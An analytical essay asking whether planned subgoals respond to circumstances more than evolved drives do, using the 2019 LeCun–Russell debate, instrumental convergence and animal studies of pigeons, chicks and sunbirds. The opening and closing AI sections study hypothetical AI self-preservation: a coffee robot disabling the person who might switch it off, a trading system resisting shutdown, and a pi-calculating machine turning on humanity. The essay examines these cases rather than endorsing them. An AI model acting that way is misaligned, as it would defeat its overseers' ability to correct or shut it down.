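# Whether planned subgoals respond to circumstances more than evolved drives do

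## The dispute and the terms it needs

Animals seek food, safety and allies because they evolved drives to do so. An agent can also seek such things because it has worked out that they will help it achieve something else, as when a person saves money to buy a house. Researchers who try to predict the behaviour of advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how much this difference matters. Optimists expect an AI system to gather resources and protect itself only as part of a plan, and so to stop when the plan no longer requires it. Pessimists answer that for most ambitious plans, gathering resources and self-protection are nearly always necessary, so the system would rarely have reason to stop.

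### The 2019 exchange

Both positions appeared in a public argument in autumn 2019. On 26 September, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They wrote that intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and skills and apply them in pursuit of a goal, but that it does not supply the goal. Natural selection gave animals their goals by building instincts for survival and reproduction into their nervous systems. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun saw no reason for them to develop a survival instinct or the impulse to dominate that comes with it.

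LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where other researchers debated it. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* is a transcript of the thread. Elliot Olds, a commenter, objected that people worry about AI because "power and survival are instrumental goals for almost any ultimate goal", not because they expect it to have instincts. A system with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist a shutdown because it could no longer earn, and it would seek power to earn more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point with a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee once it is switched off, and Russell described a small formal model in which its best policy is to disable the person who might switch it off. Russell had already told Vanity Fair that a machine with "any goal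 whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence.

Most of LeCun's replies concerned safeguards, but two were about the subgoals themselves. In the first, he wrote, "Once the robot has brought you coffee, its self-preservation instinct disappears." Later in the thread, he cited orangutans to support his claim that "instrumental subgoals are much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". Zador added that a robot that attacked people would run a considerable risk of retaliation.

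The claim in the article differs from the one in the coffee remark. If natural selection never acted on AI systems, they lack one source of self-preservation, but planning is another, and that is the one Olds and Russell meant. In the coffee remark, LeCun accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that planning could make a robot protect itself, but he says the protection would be temporary. This is a claim about how planning agents work, and the discussion soon moved from it to whether engineers would be foolish enough to build machines with bad objectives. The machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio summed up the argument as a question of whether people can handle the mismatch between a machine's objectives and human values.

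Heylighen (2026) has since given the optimists' case a fuller biological theory in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which argues that organisms have values because they must keep rebuilding themselves from a flow of food and energy that can fail at any time. A language model has no such need. If the electricity fails, the model stops and takes no step to restore the supply. Heylighen also goes further than LeCun by denying that planning would lead to self-preservation at all, arguing that no physical computer could work through all the consequences that a complete measure of value would have to cover. That seems too strong, because an agent does not need a complete measure of value to notice that a robot cannot deliver coffee without power.

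### Drives, subgoals and final goals

Heylighen borrows the idea of a "vicarious selector" from the psychologist Donald Campbell. It is an inner mechanism that does natural selection's work in advance. For example, an animal bites into a bitter berry and spits it out. Over many generations, poison would have killed the animals that swallowed such berries. The bitter taste now makes an animal reject the berry before it is poisoned. The animal does not need to know about poison or its own chances of leaving descendants. A *selected drive* is a motivation of this sort. Natural selection built it, cues trigger it, and the animal wants its object without regard to the reproductive success that explains why the drive exists.

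A *planned subgoal* is something an agent pursues only because it calculates that it serves a further goal. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, gives a homely case. Somebody wants chocolate, knows that the supermarket sells it, and puts the car keys in a pocket ready to drive there. Then the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate. The keys come out of the pocket again, since having them there was only ever a step towards the chocolate. A chain of subgoals like this one ends in a *final goal*, which the agent pursues for its own sake. (Many writers say "terminal" for final and "instrumental" for planned.)

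The same act can come from a planned subgoal or an evolved drive. Yudkowsky points out that a planner that cared only about spreading its genes would eat even without an appetite, because it would foresee that it would otherwise starve. Real animals eat because they are hungry. Similarly, people usually value survival for its own sake, whereas a machine might value it only as a means to its other goals.

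Omohundro (2013), in *rational agents have universal drives*, uses "drive" for planned subgoals that appear in a wide variety of systems, meaning a tendency that the system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, thinks the label is misleading because it suggests an inner pull that willpower sometimes resists. For example, filing a tax return is a subgoal that serves many human purposes, but nobody would say that people have a drive to do it.

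Two more terms explain why Olds and LeCun could consider much the same reasoning yet expect such different behaviour. A *stop rule* is whatever ends a bout of seeking. For a drive it may be satiety, as when an animal eats until it is full. For a plan it is usually reaching a target, and a planned subgoal takes its stop rule from the goal above it. The coffee robot has a bounded goal, one it can achieve completely, so it has no reason to stay switched on after the delivery. Olds's trading system has an open-ended goal, since there is always more money to make, and so it has no point at which to stop protecting itself. The *horizon* is how far ahead an agent considers outcomes. The coffee robot looks a few minutes ahead, while a trading system might look decades ahead and have a reason to survive throughout. Russell had introduced the coffee robot to make the pessimists' case, but LeCun based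 his reply on its short, bounded goal.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Bostrom, who gave the standard statement, calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it would make success more likely for agents with many different final goals, in many different situations. He infers that such values "are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Candidates include self-preservation, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Part of the thesis's appeal is that it would allow predictions about an agent whose final goals nobody knows. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), we need only know that the agent is minimally competent at choosing means to its ends.

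Bostrom's statement joins two claims with the word "implying". The first is about what it would help an agent to *have*, and the second is about what the agent will *do*. Much depends on whether the second follows from the first.

### What "context-sensitive" can mean

LeCun's coffee remark is about context-sensitivity, meaning how much a behaviour changes when circumstances change. Circumstances can change in several ways, and a behaviour may respond to some of these changes but not others.

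Suppose the coffee robot makes a detour to recharge its battery before it sets out. If nobody wants coffee any more, the *value of the outcome* has gone, and a robot that responds to value will skip the charger. If the owner still wants coffee but somebody has moved the coffee machine next to the robot, its existing charge is enough. The *relation between action and outcome* has then broken, because recharging no longer affects whether the coffee arrives. If the coffee is still wanted and the charge is still needed, but there is a long queue at the charger, only the *cost* of recharging has changed.

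Psychologists who study animal learning have long distinguished the value of an outcome from the action's relation to that outcome. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, call a behaviour goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that result at the moment of choice. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, define goal-directed action by the same two sensitivities and describe behaviour that shows one without the other. A signal triggers a Pavlovian response because it has come to predict something, as when a dog salivates at the sound that precedes its food. Such responses often weaken when the food loses its value, but they do not adjust to whether the response helps produce the food. A habit, a learned action that a cue triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth, typically adjusts to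 neither change. So an experiment in which an animal stops working for food that has become worthless shows sensitivity to value, but does not test sensitivity to whether the action produces the food.

Research on how behavior responds to cost borrows its central measure, elasticity, from economics. *Application of operant demand in autism and developmental disabilities* (2026) defines elasticity as the sensitivity of consumption to changes in price. "Price" here usually means effort, such as the number of lever presses that one reward requires. Demand is elastic if consumption drops sharply as the price rises, and inelastic if the animal or person keeps consuming about as much.

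A planner has another reason to consider what pursuing a subgoal might use up or damage, because all its subgoals serve the same final goal. In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine a baker who cares only about making one chocolate cake and has run out of cocoa. On the way to the shop, the baker will take care not to smash the eggs, since the cake needs them too. The final goal therefore limits how the baker gets cocoa, without anyone having to specify those limits. But they protect only what the cake needs, so the baker wouldn't mind if the oven melted once the cake was done.

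### Strength is something else

LeCun's other remark, that subgoals are "much weaker" than hardwired objectives, is about the strength of a motive, meaning how much effort it produces while it is active. Weakness and responsiveness are separate properties, even though a weak motive gives way easily. Experiments with rats show how much the two can differ.

In *A common limiter circuit for opioid choice and relapse*, Heinsbroek, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) let 27 rats work for food and for heroin, and raised the amount of work required in steps. When little work was required, the rats took more food than heroin, which suggests that food was the stronger motive. As the requirement rose, they gave up food faster, and they tolerated a higher requirement for heroin before their consumption fell away. The researchers concluded from this resistance to increasing work that the rats valued heroin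 more. Someone who had watched only the sessions that required little work would have wrongly predicted what the rats did when more was required.

Behavioural momentum theory, an account of why some behaviour persists under disruption, makes a similar distinction. As *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) summarises it, how often an animal responds depends on the link between response and reward, while resistance to change depends on how much reward the whole setting has supplied. Rewards given regardless of response should therefore make the animal respond less often but make the behaviour harder to disrupt.

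Planned subgoals can have the opposite combination of properties, being both very strong and completely responsive. Yudkowsky describes someone desperate to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. If that person came to believe that penicillin would kill her, they would fight just as hard to keep it from her. The effort comes from the wish to save the sister, so its direction changes as soon as the belief about penicillin does. A subgoal can evidently be as strong as the final goal behind it, at least when the final goal depends on it. LeCun may still be right that subgoals are weaker in practice, but that claim needs separate evidence, because it does not follow from the robot's indifference to survival after the coffee has arrived.

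### How readily an agent stops, and how often it has reason to

An *occasion to stop* is a moment when further seeking would do more harm than good. For a planner, the final goal is the standard for judging harm and good. For a selected drive, the standard has to come from outside the drive, and reproductive success is the natural choice. Let *q* be the share of moments that are occasions to stop, and let *r* be the probability that the agent stops on such an occasion. If the agent stops only on these occasions, it stops at a share *q* × *r* of all moments.

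Suppose a hypothetical animal stops on only half of the occasions when it should (*r* = 0.5), and lives where food often isn't worth the trouble (*q* = 0.4). It stops at 20 per cent of moments. A nearly perfect planner (*r* = 0.99) whose goal almost always benefits from more resources (*q* = 0.01) stops at about 1 per cent. The planner is far more acquisitive than the animal, even though it is also far more context-sensitive.

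The optimists' point about planned subgoals concerns *r* and the pessimists' reply concerns *q*, so the two don't contradict each other, and at least some pessimists say so. *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that in a well-functioning mind instrumental goals last only as long as they are useful. It adds that a robot without a survival instinct might sacrifice itself more readily than a human would, if that were the best way to get the coffee delivered. Yet it expects an advanced AI to want factories and a long life, because these would help with goals as different as calculating digits of pi, filling the universe with diamond and keeping a reward button pressed.

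So the reply works only if *q* is small, and the usefulness of resources does not establish that. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates the two parts of Bostrom's statement for this reason. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but most people don't try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take years and would probably fail. An agent that wanted only to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources first, since that would delay the milk. Zador's remark about retaliation is also relevant, because a moment when self-protection has large enough drawbacks is an occasion to stop.

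*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds a further gap. An agent may have several final goals with different weights, and survival may serve one of them without serving the whole set. Someone who wants to see next year's harvest and to keep a dangerous promise has a reason to stay alive, but may on balance do better to take the risk. Even if Russell is right that any goal gives a reason to survive, that does not settle what such an agent will do.

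A high *r* is also less reassuring than it sounds, because an agent that drops a subgoal when it stops being useful will take it up again when it becomes useful. Bostrom imagines a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and which cooperates with people for as long as cooperation yields the most digits. If its situation changed so that it expected more digits from destroying humanity, its conduct would change at once, for the same reason that the coffee robot lets its owner turn it off.

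## Drives that persist when they no longer pay

The coffee robot can check whether the coffee has arrived, but an animal with an evolved drive has no further goal to check that drive against.

### How selection builds a drive

In a hypothetical population, birds differ in how readily they peck at small specks on the ground, and chicks inherit some of this difference from their parents. Many of the specks are seeds, so the birds that peck more readily eat better and leave more young. After enough generations, nearly every bird pecks at specks. No bird ever estimated how many offspring it would have if it pecked or did something else. Differences in survival over thousands of lives made pecking common, and each living bird inherits only the urge to peck when it sees a speck.

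In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, a founding text of evolutionary psychology, Tooby and Cosmides (1992) write, "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." An adaptation is an inherited feature that spread because it helped ancestors reproduce. A fitness-maximizer would work out, in each situation, which action would leave the most descendants. An adaptation-executer responds to the cues in front of it with whatever behaviour its inherited machinery produces. They reason that selection has no access to a particular animal in a particular situation, so it cannot tailor behaviour to what that situation requires. In a later text, they add that a change in brain design had to improve performance in ways that helped the change spread, on balance across the species' whole range and many generations. Brains therefore reflect the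 tasks that ancestors faced and the lasting features of their surroundings.

If the environment changes faster than natural selection can keep up, a response that used to help may become useless or harmful. Biologists call this *evolutionary mismatch*. For example, hedgehogs roll into a ball when they sense danger, which works well against most predators but very badly against cars.

Something can execute instructions and still pursue a goal, as a chess program does when it plays to win. The program's instructions make it evaluate the position on the board, even if no game has ever reached that position before, but nothing in the hedgehog's response evaluates whether rolling up works against a car. Executing a fixed response and pursuing a goal would lead to much the same behaviour in the environment where the response evolved and to different behaviour only in a new one, so the useful evidence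 comes from situations that the animals' ancestors never met.

### Coins and instinctive drift

*The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes several cases, discovered by accident, in which animals persisted in behavior that brought them no food. Keller and Marian Breland ran a business that used food rewards to train animals for exhibits and television commercials, and they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. They wanted a raccoon to put money in a piggy bank. It quickly learned to pick up a coin for food. When it also had to drop the coin into a metal box, it rubbed the coin against the box, pulled it out again and clutched it for several seconds before letting go. When it had to deposit two coins for each reward, it spent seconds or even minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box. The rubbing brought no food and got worse over time,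 so the Brelands gave up on the exhibit.

Pigs had a similar problem, but it took longer to appear. Each pig had to carry large wooden coins to a bank, usually four or five for one reward. At first it did this briskly, but over weeks or months it began to drop the coins on the way, root at them with its snout and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig needed about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and earned less food than it needed for the day. The trainers suspected that the pigs weren't hungry enough, but making the pigs hungrier increased the rooting.

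The Brelands trained raccoons and pigs to drop coins for food, but the animals' behaviour drifted towards the ways they naturally handle what they eat. Raccoons rub and wash prey such as crayfish, and pigs root for food. The Brelands called this *instinctive drift*. They stressed that the animals were working harder and delaying their reward, when dropping the coin would have brought food at once.

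The raccoon and the pigs show that an evolved way of handling food can displace an action that would get the animal more food, and that hunger can make this worse. The food stayed valuable to the animals throughout, and they ended up with less of it, so these cases don't show an animal gathering food it has no use for. The behaviour was also partly learned, because the raccoon applied its evolved way of handling food to coins only after training had paired them with food.

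These are trainers' reports without control groups, and they describe the failures of a business that usually succeeded. The Brelands give a failure rate for only one of the exhibits with food-handling problems, in which a chicken had to peck a toy capsule off a slide. Most chickens learned the task, but about 20 per cent failed because they dragged capsules into the cage and pounded them on the floor, as chickens do to break open seed pods or kill insects.

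### Pigeons that peck away their food

Experiments with pigeons gave researchers much better control over what an animal stood to lose. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes the first of these experiments, in which Brown and Jenkins lit up a small disc on the wall, called a key, shortly before delivering grain. The grain came whatever the pigeon did. Even so, 68 of 70 pigeons pecked the key within 160 trials, most of them for the first time between trials 20 and 40. Pigeons in control groups, for which the light did not precede food, did not peck reliably.

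The pecking seems to depend more on an inherited response than on practice at eating. Chicks force-fed since hatching have never pecked at food, but they still approach and peck a lit key if food follows it. They ignore the key if sand follows.

Williams and Williams then penalised pecking in a 1969 experiment. A peck now turned off the light and cancelled the food for that trial, so a pigeon could get all the available food by not pecking. Lesaint, Sigaud and Khamassi (2014), in *Accounting for Negative Automaintenance in Pigeons*, report that the birds pecked less than they would have without the penalty, but most kept pecking and lost a significant amount of food. Only one pigeon collected more than 90 per cent of the available food.

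In *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, Schwartz tested whether the birds pecked because they found it rewarding to turn off the light. He left the light on after a peck but still cancelled the food. The pigeons pecked on 50 to 66 per cent of trials, so they lost at least half their food for no visible effect. They held back on roughly a third to a half of trials. That share is *r*, the probability that an agent stops when it should, and it would be close to 1 for a planner that understood the rule.

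Schwartz and Williams concluded in *The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* that pigeons were nevertheless sensitive to the penalty, although it did not eliminate pecking. They compared trials with a red key, on which pecks cancelled food, with trials with a white key, on which pecks had no effect. In another of the 1969 experiments, Williams and Williams lit a second, harmless key alongside the one that cancelled food. The pigeons mostly pecked the harmless key and soon switched when the experimenters swapped the keys' roles without any signal, so they could redirect the peck more easily than they could suppress it.

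A pigeon's pecking may come from two sources. Schwartz and Williams (1972) reported in *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon* that short pecks were equally frequent whether or not they were rewarded, while the frequency of long pecks depended on reward. They proposed that the short pecks belong to the pigeon's normal feeding pattern and that the long ones are controlled by their consequences. If so, it makes little sense to ask how sensitive the pigeon as a whole is to context, because an inherited response and a learned one produce movements that look almost the same.

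Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, turned this competition into a small mathematical model. On each trial the simulated pigeon either pecks or holds back, and it learns from experience what each choice brings. Holding back comes to have a value *q*(hold) of 1 and pecking a value *q*(peck) of 0. The pigeon also learns *v*, the average amount of food that follows the light. The inherited response adds a push towards pecking in proportion to *v*, because a light that predicts food attracts pecks whatever they achieve. The probability of holding back is

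*p*(hold) = σ( μ [ (1 − ω)(*q*(hold) − *q*(peck)) − ω*v* ] )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, μ sets how strongly the bird favours the better-scoring option, and ω, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the inherited response against the learned one.

With μ at 5, the simulated pigeon ends up holding back on nearly every trial when ω is 0.2 and on about 40 per cent of trials when ω is 0.8. When ω is 2/3, it ends up holding back on exactly half, whatever the value of μ. More learning would not help, since by then the pigeon already has the correct values for both choices. Each time the bird holds back, food follows the light, which raises *v* and makes the light more attractive on the next trial.

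Researchers still dispute how large the effect is in real pigeons. Sanabria and colleagues later ran a similar procedure and saw far less pecking. According to them, the pigeons pecked no more than pigeons do after a light has stopped predicting food. Lesaint and colleagues reproduced both results with one model, mainly by changing the weight of the inherited response, and they suggest that the two groups contained different kinds of bird. But they set that weight by hand to match each result, so the simulation shows only that individual differences could explain the conflict. The procedures also differed in that the later one kept the light on for a fixed time even if the pigeon pecked.

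### Chicks and the retreating cup

In the third experiment, food moved away from an animal that approached it. Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, trained 40 very young chicks to eat from a cup and then tested them, hungry, in a long narrow alley. Sensors tracked each chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction as the chick. For 20 chicks the cup moved twice as far as they did, so if a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the cup, the cup retreated 20 and the gap grew by 10. To eat, the chick had to walk away so that the cup caught up with it from behind. For the 20 control chicks the cup moved half as far as they did, and they could reach it by walking towards it, though further than usual.

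Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, each lasting up to a minute. When only the cup moved, chicks that had to walk away succeeded on 35 per cent of trials, compared with 99 per cent for their controls. When everything the chick could see moved with the cup, the figures were 22 and 94 per cent. With the motor switched off, every group reached the cup on at least 96 per cent of trials, so the chicks had not become too tired or frightened to walk to it.

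Ten days of practice did not solve the problem, and some chicks got worse. Chicks in the version where only the cup moved learned at first to go to a piece of shiny tape that marked the right spot, where they turned and ate. Later they started to turn too early and chased the cup up and down the alley. One chick in the other version succeeded on 54 of its last 60 trials by facing the wall and stepping sideways with its eyes on the tape above the cup. Whenever it lowered its head too soon and saw the cup, it chased the cup like the others, though it gave up sooner.

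Hershberger explains the chicks' behavior with a feedback loop rather than a drive. In this account, a chick selects something to approach, and the loop moves its legs to bring that thing closer, much as a thermostat turns on the heating to reach a set temperature. Reversing the effect of each step makes the loop increase the distance it normally reduces. Dayan and colleagues instead treat the behavior as another case of an evolved approach response overriding what the animal has learned. Under either account, the chicks were right to want the food but went about getting it the wrong way. The experiment can't settle which account is right, and it is weak evidence about adult birds because the chicks had grown up in small, mostly dark cages.

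This also happens in less contrived settings. Dayan and colleagues cite old observations by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler of dogs separated from food by a bent fence. When Köhler released the dogs some way back, they ran round the fence to the food, but when he released them close to it, they ran straight at the food and did not reach it.

All three experiments broke the relation between action and outcome, but none made the food worthless, so they cannot show whether an animal keeps seeking something it no longer needs. Dayan and colleagues argue that the inherited system need not have different goals from the learned one, and that its weakness is a small, rigid set of actions, mostly approach and withdrawal. These animals are therefore poor evidence that drives produce relentless accumulation, since a planner with the same appetite would have obtained more food.

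The experimenters also chose, or happened on, situations where a generally good rule fails. Food seldom moves away from an animal at twice the animal's speed, and approaching whatever predicts food nearly always helps. Pigeons even learn to peck a key faster when food simply follows the light than when they must peck to get it. If occasions to hold back are this rare in the wild, so that *q* is close to zero, a low *r* does an animal very little harm and selection to raise it is weak. Drives can be more responsive where the benefit of seeking often changed over a species' history.

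### The appetite for sugar

Human taste is the usual example of a drive that persists after the environment it evolved in has changed. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* points out that if taste buds tracked fitness, people who ate too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Yudkowsky's essay on the site Read the Sequences traces the mismatch to ancestors who ate foods such as apples and roast rabbit and sometimes came close to starving. People now have the same taste buds in a world of cheap chocolate and constant advertising.

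This explanation is plausible, but it combines everyday observation with a reconstruction of the past, and it is more about what people like than what they do. Someone can still find chocolate delicious and not buy any. A better test is a case where liking conflicts with a plan, as when a dieter eats a cream bun. Dayan and colleagues compare three explanations for this. The dieter may discount the future so steeply at short delays that a bun within reach briefly outweighs better health later. An emotional system with only short-term aims may overpower deliberation. Or the sight of the bun may trigger an inherited approach response, as the lit key does in pigeons.

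They favour the third but do not think it explains everything, because people also discount the near future steeply in purely intellectual tasks, where there is nothing to approach. A broken diet is therefore weak evidence that an evolved drive has overridden a plan. An experiment by Guitart-Masip and colleagues, which Lesaint and colleagues cite, is closer to the pigeons' situation. Many participants struggled to learn to get a reward by *not* acting, although the task tested readiness to act, not appetite for food.

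## Selected drives that follow costs and benefits

The experiments in which pigeons' and chicks' drives seemed not to respond to results used situations that the animals' ancestors hardly ever met. A fairer test would use a drive whose benefits rose and fell throughout a species' history, because animals that followed it at the wrong times would have left fewer young. One example is defending a food supply. A bird that chases rivals away from its flowers keeps more nectar for itself but uses a lot of energy.

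### Sunbirds and the price of nectar

The golden-winged sunbird is an African bird that gets most of its energy from nectar. A male sometimes drives other sunbirds away from a patch of flowers and sometimes feeds alongside them. In 1975 the ornithologists Frank Gill and Larry Wolf published a study of this behaviour in Kenya. According to Sridhar's summary in *Revisiting Gill and Wolf 1975* (2020), holding a territory was worth the effort when nectar levels were low but not when they were high.

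A sunbird needs only about 13 kilocalories a day. If the flowers it defends hold more nectar than undefended ones, it collects this energy sooner and can spend the rest of the day sitting, which uses less energy than foraging. When all the flowers are full, it finishes quickly anyway, so defending even a rich patch can save it very little time.

*Modeling Resource Competition*, a set of lecture notes from the College of the Holy Cross, calculates how long a sunbird must forage each day. The bird uses 0.4 kilocalories in an hour of sitting, about 1.0 in an hour of foraging and 3.0 in an hour of chasing intruders. Gill and Wolf estimated these figures from studies of other birds. A flower visit takes about 1.5 seconds, and a microlitre of nectar supplies 0.0007 kilocalories. A bird that finds *V* microlitres in each flower therefore has to forage for 7.74/*V* hours a day.

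Suppose undefended flowers hold 2 microlitres of nectar and defended ones hold 3. Defence then cuts a bird's daily foraging from 3.87 hours to 2.58, saving about 1.3 hours. Sitting uses 0.6 kilocalories an hour less than foraging, so spending that time sitting saves 0.78 kilocalories. Chasing uses 2.6 kilocalories an hour more than sitting, so the bird can chase for 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, before it uses up the energy saved. Gill and Wolf found that the birds typically spent about 17 minutes a day on defence.

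In general, the longest defence that pays for itself, in hours per day, is

*T* = (0.6 / 2.6) × 7.74 × (1/*V*ᵤ − 1/*V*ₐ)

where *V*ᵤ is the nectar in an undefended flower and *V*ₐ the nectar in a defended one. If defence always raises the amount by half, the results are:

| Nectar without defence | Nectar with defence | Foraging saved per day | Defence this pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 µl | 1.5 µl | 155 minutes | 36 minutes |
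| 2 µl | 3 µl | 77 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 4 µl | 6 µl | 39 minutes | 9 minutes |

A bird that has to spend 17 minutes on defence gains clearly at the lowest nectar level, roughly breaks even at the middle one and loses at the highest.

The close match between 18 and 17 minutes is partly luck. A table in the same notes counts the full 3 kilocalories for each hour of defence, without subtracting what the bird would have used while sitting, and this lowers the break-even point to about 16 minutes. Better measurements of feeding also give about 16 minutes. Gill and Wolf (1978), in *Comparative Foraging Efficiencies of Some Montane Sunbirds in Kenya*, timed flower visits at 1.24 seconds on average and found that the birds left about a tenth of the nectar behind. With those figures, a bird that defended for 17 minutes would lose slightly. None of these calculations includes the risk of injury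 in a fight. In all of them, the time worth spending on defence halves when nectar levels double.

The birds' behaviour in the field fits that pattern. In *Nectar Loss by Golden-Winged Sunbirds to Competitors* (1979), Gill and Wolf reported on two seasons at the same sites. The summer of 1973 was dry and flowers were scarce. Sunbirds crowded into the few fields in bloom, and some males defended territories strongly. The 1975 season was wetter, with more flowers, and the birds generally did not defend them.

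According to the model, a male in 1975 would at best have broken even by defending flowers. Males got 2.7 microlitres per flower without any defence. A bird that spent 2 per cent of its time on defence would have needed 4.0 microlitres per flower to do equally well, and one that spent 3 per cent would have needed 5.5. The flowers would have yielded 4.4 on average if no other bird had fed from them, but even territorial males lost about 8 per cent of their nectar to intruders, which would have reduced the yield to almost exactly 4.0. On some days undefended flowers yielded only 1 to 1.5 microlitres, and males did then occasionally defend them. The two seasons also differed in other ways, such as the supply of insects, which weakens the comparison.

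A sunbird can behave like this without calculating anything. It may simply chase rivals more readily when its flowers are poor or it is hungry, as long as that tendency served its ancestors well. This is still a selected drive, but one of its cues tracks whether defending the flowers is worthwhile. The drive even works in large fields of this flower, which Gill and Wolf point out are a by-product of the past 50 to 100 years of farming in the Rift Valley. Presumably it still works there because a nearly empty flower offers a sunbird as little food in a fallow field as it did elsewhere. A hedgehog's cue for rolling up, by contrast, does not indicate whether the threat is a fox or a car.

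Other nectar-feeding birds fit the energy model less well. *Residency in white-eared hummingbirds (Hylocharis leucotis)* reports that residents tended to chase intruders regardless of the intruder's size or the territory's quality, although they varied in how much they let intruders use the flowers. In *Economics of Breeding Territoriality in Male Calliope Hummingbirds*, Armstrong could not explain breeding males' territories by the energy they protected, and suggested that the territories may matter for courtship. If so, the males could be responding well to a benefit that nectar measurements miss. A researcher needs to know all the benefits of a behaviour before concluding that the drive behind it ignores circumstances.

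### Fullness and food stores

The sunbird calculation depends on the assumption that the bird needs 13 kilocalories a day and gains little from more. A bird that could use any amount of nectar, foraged through all ten of its active hours and never ran out of flowers would gain most by defending the rich flowers that real sunbirds share. If 17 minutes of defence raised the yield from 2 to 3 microlitres per flower, this bird would end the day about 15 kilocalories better off, after subtracting the energy used in all its activity. If the same defence raised the yield from 4 to 6 microlitres, the gain would be about 30 kilocalories.

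Satiety keeps most animals from behaving like the insatiable bird. As an animal eats, signals from its gut and energy reserves reduce its hunger until it stops. Natural selection could favour this stop rule because food beyond a certain point does an animal little good. Food takes time to find and digest, and a heavy bird flies less well. The animal knows none of these reasons and stops only because it no longer feels hungry.

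Satiety also seems to limit how much food some animals will defend. Kodric-Brown and Brown (1978), in *Influence of Economics, Interspecific Competition, and Sexual Dimorphism on Territoriality*, studied migrating rufous hummingbirds in Arizona, whose territories differed 100-fold in area but only 5-fold in number of flowers. This pattern makes sense if each bird claims roughly the flowers it needs, but a drive for land as such would not produce it. Fruit bats appear to defend no food where there is far more than they can eat. *Fruit bats adjust their foraging strategies to urban environments* estimates that an average fig tree in the study area offered 27 kilograms of ripe fruit a night, enough for about 185 bats. The researchers never saw more than ten bats in one tree, and they saw no bat try to keep others out.

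The stock-trading system from the 2019 debate has an open-ended goal, so it has no equivalent of a full stomach. It could still stop if the next dollar cost more to earn than it was worth, but it would have to detect that from its circumstances. In this respect the coffee robot, whose goal is bounded, is more like an animal with a well-tuned appetite than like the trading system, even though both machines are planners.

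Animals that store food can keep gathering it long after they have eaten enough, so fullness alone cannot determine when they stop. Hurly (1992), in *Energetic reserves of marsh tits*, found that these small woodland birds stored more food when their supply varied than when it was constant. A reserve is worth more when the next meal is uncertain. The marsh tits' response does not show that they foresee going hungry, since an evolved tendency to store more food after an unreliable spell would have the same effect. Scrub-jays that store food for the next morning are a better test of foresight.

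### When a fixed drive is the better design

Selection can produce drives as flexible as the sunbird's, but some drives are rigid. One reason is that an animal has to notice its circumstances to respond to them, and this may take time, energy and brain tissue that it could use for something else.

A simple model shows when the price is worth paying. Suppose that seeking some resource pays in a share *p* of the situations an animal meets, with a gain of *g* each time. In the remaining share, 1 − *p*, seeking brings a loss of *l*. An animal with a fixed drive seeks every time, and its average result is

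*pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*

Another animal reads a cue that always shows correctly whether seeking will pay. It seeks only when it should and so avoids every loss, but reading the cue costs *s* in every situation. Its average result is

*pg* − *s*

Both animals collect the same gains, so *g* makes no difference to which of them does better. The fixed drive wins when

*s* > (1 − *p*)*l*

In other words, ignorance is the better design when the cue costs more than the mistakes it would prevent.

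Suppose an animal gains *g* = 1 by seeking when it helps, loses *l* = 1 by seeking when it doesn't, and loses *s* = 0.1 by checking a cue first. If seeking helps in 95 per cent of situations, the fixed drive gains 0.90 on average and the cue-reader 0.85, so selection would favour the animal that never checks. If seeking helps in only 30 per cent of situations, the fixed drive loses 0.40 on average, while the cue-reader gains 0.20. With these values, the two do equally well when seeking helps in 90 per cent of situations (*p* = 0.9).

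Real cues are sometimes wrong, which favours the fixed drive further. At *p* = 0.8, an animal that reads a perfect cue gets 0.70, compared with 0.60 for one with the fixed drive. If the cue is wrong 15 per cent of the time, the animal reading it misses some gains and suffers some losses, and its result falls to 0.55. Severe losses favour reading the cue. If seeking still succeeds 95 per cent of the time but each mistake loses 5 instead of 1, the right-hand side of the condition rises from 0.05 to 0.25. That is more than the 0.1 it takes to read a perfect cue, so reading it is worthwhile. This would help explain how an animal can be careless about small wastes of effort and very alert to predators.

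In the earlier comparison of *q* and *r*, *q* is 1 − *p*, the share of moments that are occasions to stop. An animal with the fixed drive never stops, so its *r* is zero, while an animal that reads a perfect cue has an *r* of 1. When *p* is 0.95, the animal with the fixed drive seeks all the time and the cue reader seeks 95 per cent of the time, so an observer who watched both for an afternoon might not be able to tell them apart.

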